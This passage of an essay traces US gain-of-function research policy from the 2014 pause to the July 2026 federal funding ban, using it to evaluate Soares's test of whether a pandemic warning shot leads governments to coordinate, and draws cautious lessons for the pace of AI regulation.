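Soares made a global ban on this research his test of whether a warning shot could lead governments to coordinate on AI. The test applies whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory, because the pandemic showed everyone what a new pathogen could do.

When he reported on the test in October 2022, the evidence supported him. The American government was still funding gain-of-function research. President Biden's main spending plan had originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but that money had been dropped. One commenter blamed a lack of grassroots support, while another pointed out that smaller sums had survived. LawrenceC thought a ban on gain-of-function research should be about as easy as the ban on chemical weapons had been, because the research had little benefit and a massive downside. But LawrenceC also thought that governments find it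 easier to extend what they already do than to stop, and they had been funding this research for a long time.

One reader asked Soares whether he would noticeably change his view of warning shots if the research were restricted within the next year. It wasn't restricted in that time, and a federal ban came nearly four years later.

### American policy from 2014 to the missed deadline

It is difficult to write a rule for gain-of-function research because the term is so broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that "gain of function" can refer to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and that such mutations often occur naturally. Policymakers have had to pick out the experiments that could produce something much more dangerous.

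US attempts to restrict gain-of-function research began well before COVID-19. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, describes how little the pause and the rules that followed it achieved. In 2017 the first Trump administration allowed funding to restart, provided that a panel in the health department weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. The panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Britschgi also says that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, paid for gain-of-function work on coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause and that the panel never vetted it. Officials have disputed that this work met the definition of gain-of-function research.

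The Biden administration's 2024 policy merged four earlier documents, as NIH explained to researchers. It was meant to clarify which experiments needed the extra review, but it left funding agencies to decide which qualified. The policy never took effect, though universities had made plans to follow it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

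On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The order ended funding for such work in countries like China, suspended funding elsewhere and set a deadline of 2 September for a lasting policy. NIH carried out the suspension through its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June. According to a University of Maine summary that quotes the update, NIH would terminate support for such work by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

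In July NIH suspended 40 projects, almost none of them in virology. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis was an odd target for a crackdown on pandemic risk, because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by leaving even obvious cases off the list. His accusation comes from one side of the dispute, but both supporters and opponents of restrictions had reason to dislike the list.

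The September deadline passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until it let him go in August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. The disputes he knew of were about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the process on national-security grounds. Britschgi suggests that inattention may also have contributed, because the White House science office responsible for the policy was also writing the administration's AI policy. If so, the office's workload is the kind of shared cause that Mary Hesse's test is meant to identify, since an overloaded office could neglect either subject.

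### The ban of July 2026

The ban finally came in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. NIH director Bhattacharya announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and called it the first explicit prohibition.

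Many projects will be classed as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists first assess their own proposals and sign a statement, which their institution certifies. Proposals in the "potential" category then go to a new government-wide review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that this approach replaces oversight based on a list of particular pathogens. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare a project harmless. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

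These checks address an obvious weakness in the earlier policies, which left the funding agencies to police themselves. The checks still depend on scientists to recognise and report dangerous projects, much as California depends on AI developers to describe their own risks.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the paused projects will stay paused until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The guidance for research institutions was due within 120 days, by 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in research rules, was still telling institutions to watch for it. There is no sign that NIH has issued it since.

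A companion policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA came even later. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* gives the policy's release date as 5 November 2026, about 15 months after the original deadline. This time NIH issued its own guidance eight days later, so the agency can work quickly once it has clear instructions. NIST, which also houses the federal centre that tests frontier models, will set the screening standards and check whether screeners meet them.

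| Task | Deadline | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on gain-of-function research | 2 September 2025 | Released on 28 July 2026 |
| Policy on screening DNA orders | Early August 2025 | Released on 5 November 2026 |
| Gain-of-function guidance for institutions | 17 November 2026 | Still pending |
| Agencies' rules for putting the ban into their grants | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

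The late guidance affects the two sides of the dispute differently. Projects that NIH has already flagged can't restart, which holds up scientists whose flagged work is harmless. But the agency, which failed to flag risky virology in 2025, has still not told institutions how it will identify such work under the new policy. Until it does, the ban could miss the most dangerous research, even though its wording is strict.

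### Whether the ban makes preparedness worse

Some scientists think the ban itself is a mistake. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer laboratories and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), hospital infection specialist Shahbaz Salehi argued that preventing infections requires studying the pathogens that pose the greatest risk.

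Other critics want strict rules but doubt these. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording could complicate the rules. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thought the policy could be either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网.

The policy allows work on essential medical products and includes a faster review for emergencies. These provisions answer part of the objection, but a scientist who can't tell in advance whether an experiment is legal may still choose a safer subject. Nobody knows yet how much useful research the country will lose. If the critics are right, the ban shows that a government can act on a warning without acting well. Soares had asked for a sane response, and he allowed that people who know the field might prefer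 other measures to a ban on gain-of-function research.

### What the result says about Soares's test

Governments have still failed by the standard Soares set, because he asked about a global ban and the American policy covers only US federal funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new law. The policy only encourages institutions that receive no federal funds to follow similar procedures, although ignoring this advice may affect their chances of getting federal funding later. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, even when it designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

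But Soares had described the progress by 2022 as approximately nothing, and a national funding ban is more than nothing. A made-up example shows why the national ban can matter more than the absence of a global one. Suppose a pessimist gave a 10% chance that the United States would ban funding by 2026 and a 1% chance of a global ban, while a more hopeful person gave 30% and 3%. Someone who first found the two views equally plausible should now give the hopeful one a probability of 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The absence of a global ban hardly changes this, because both people expected it. These figures measure only confidence that governments will restrict dangerous research after a warning. The effect on a forecast about AI would be smaller, and smaller still if the ban does not work.

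It is also unclear how much the pandemic contributed to the 2025 ban, since the Obama administration had paused some of this funding in 2014 without a pandemic. The ban followed a change in who held office. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., both say that this type of research created the virus in Wuhan, which remains disputed. This supports Fabian Schimpf's explanation for the earlier inaction, since the ban came under officials who rejected the view that the virus came from animals. For AI, this suggests that a warning shot may do little until people who see it as a warning are in charge, though in this case that took only one election.

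Another commenter on Soares's post, who worked on changing institutions, said that campaigners normally expect major reforms to take six to ten years. By that standard the ban was not slow, since it came about six and a half years after WHO declared an emergency. At METR's faster rate, the length of task that AI models can handle would double 18 times in that time, so governments that respond at a normal speed could do reasonably well on gain-of-function research and still be far too late for AI.

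The ban is especially useful for comparing the two fields because it concerns pandemics but required slow rulemaking rather than an emergency response. Nobody had to produce swabs or deliver vaccines, yet the government still missed deadlines, wrote vague definitions and reversed its policy when presidents changed. Europe's AI Act has also run late, and Washington has reversed its own AI rules, although a few of the AI duties took effect on time. These similarities suggest that many of the problems come from rulemaking itself and would affect AI even if governments became much better at handling outbreaks.

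The ban is still an easier kind of restriction than most AI rules would be, because the government could act mainly by withholding funding. Officials could also keep flagged projects on hold while they argued about the details. Private investors fund frontier models, so development normally continues when an AI rule is late. To change that, Congress would have to require permission before training or release, and it has not yet imposed an equivalent requirement even on privately funded work on dangerous pathogens.
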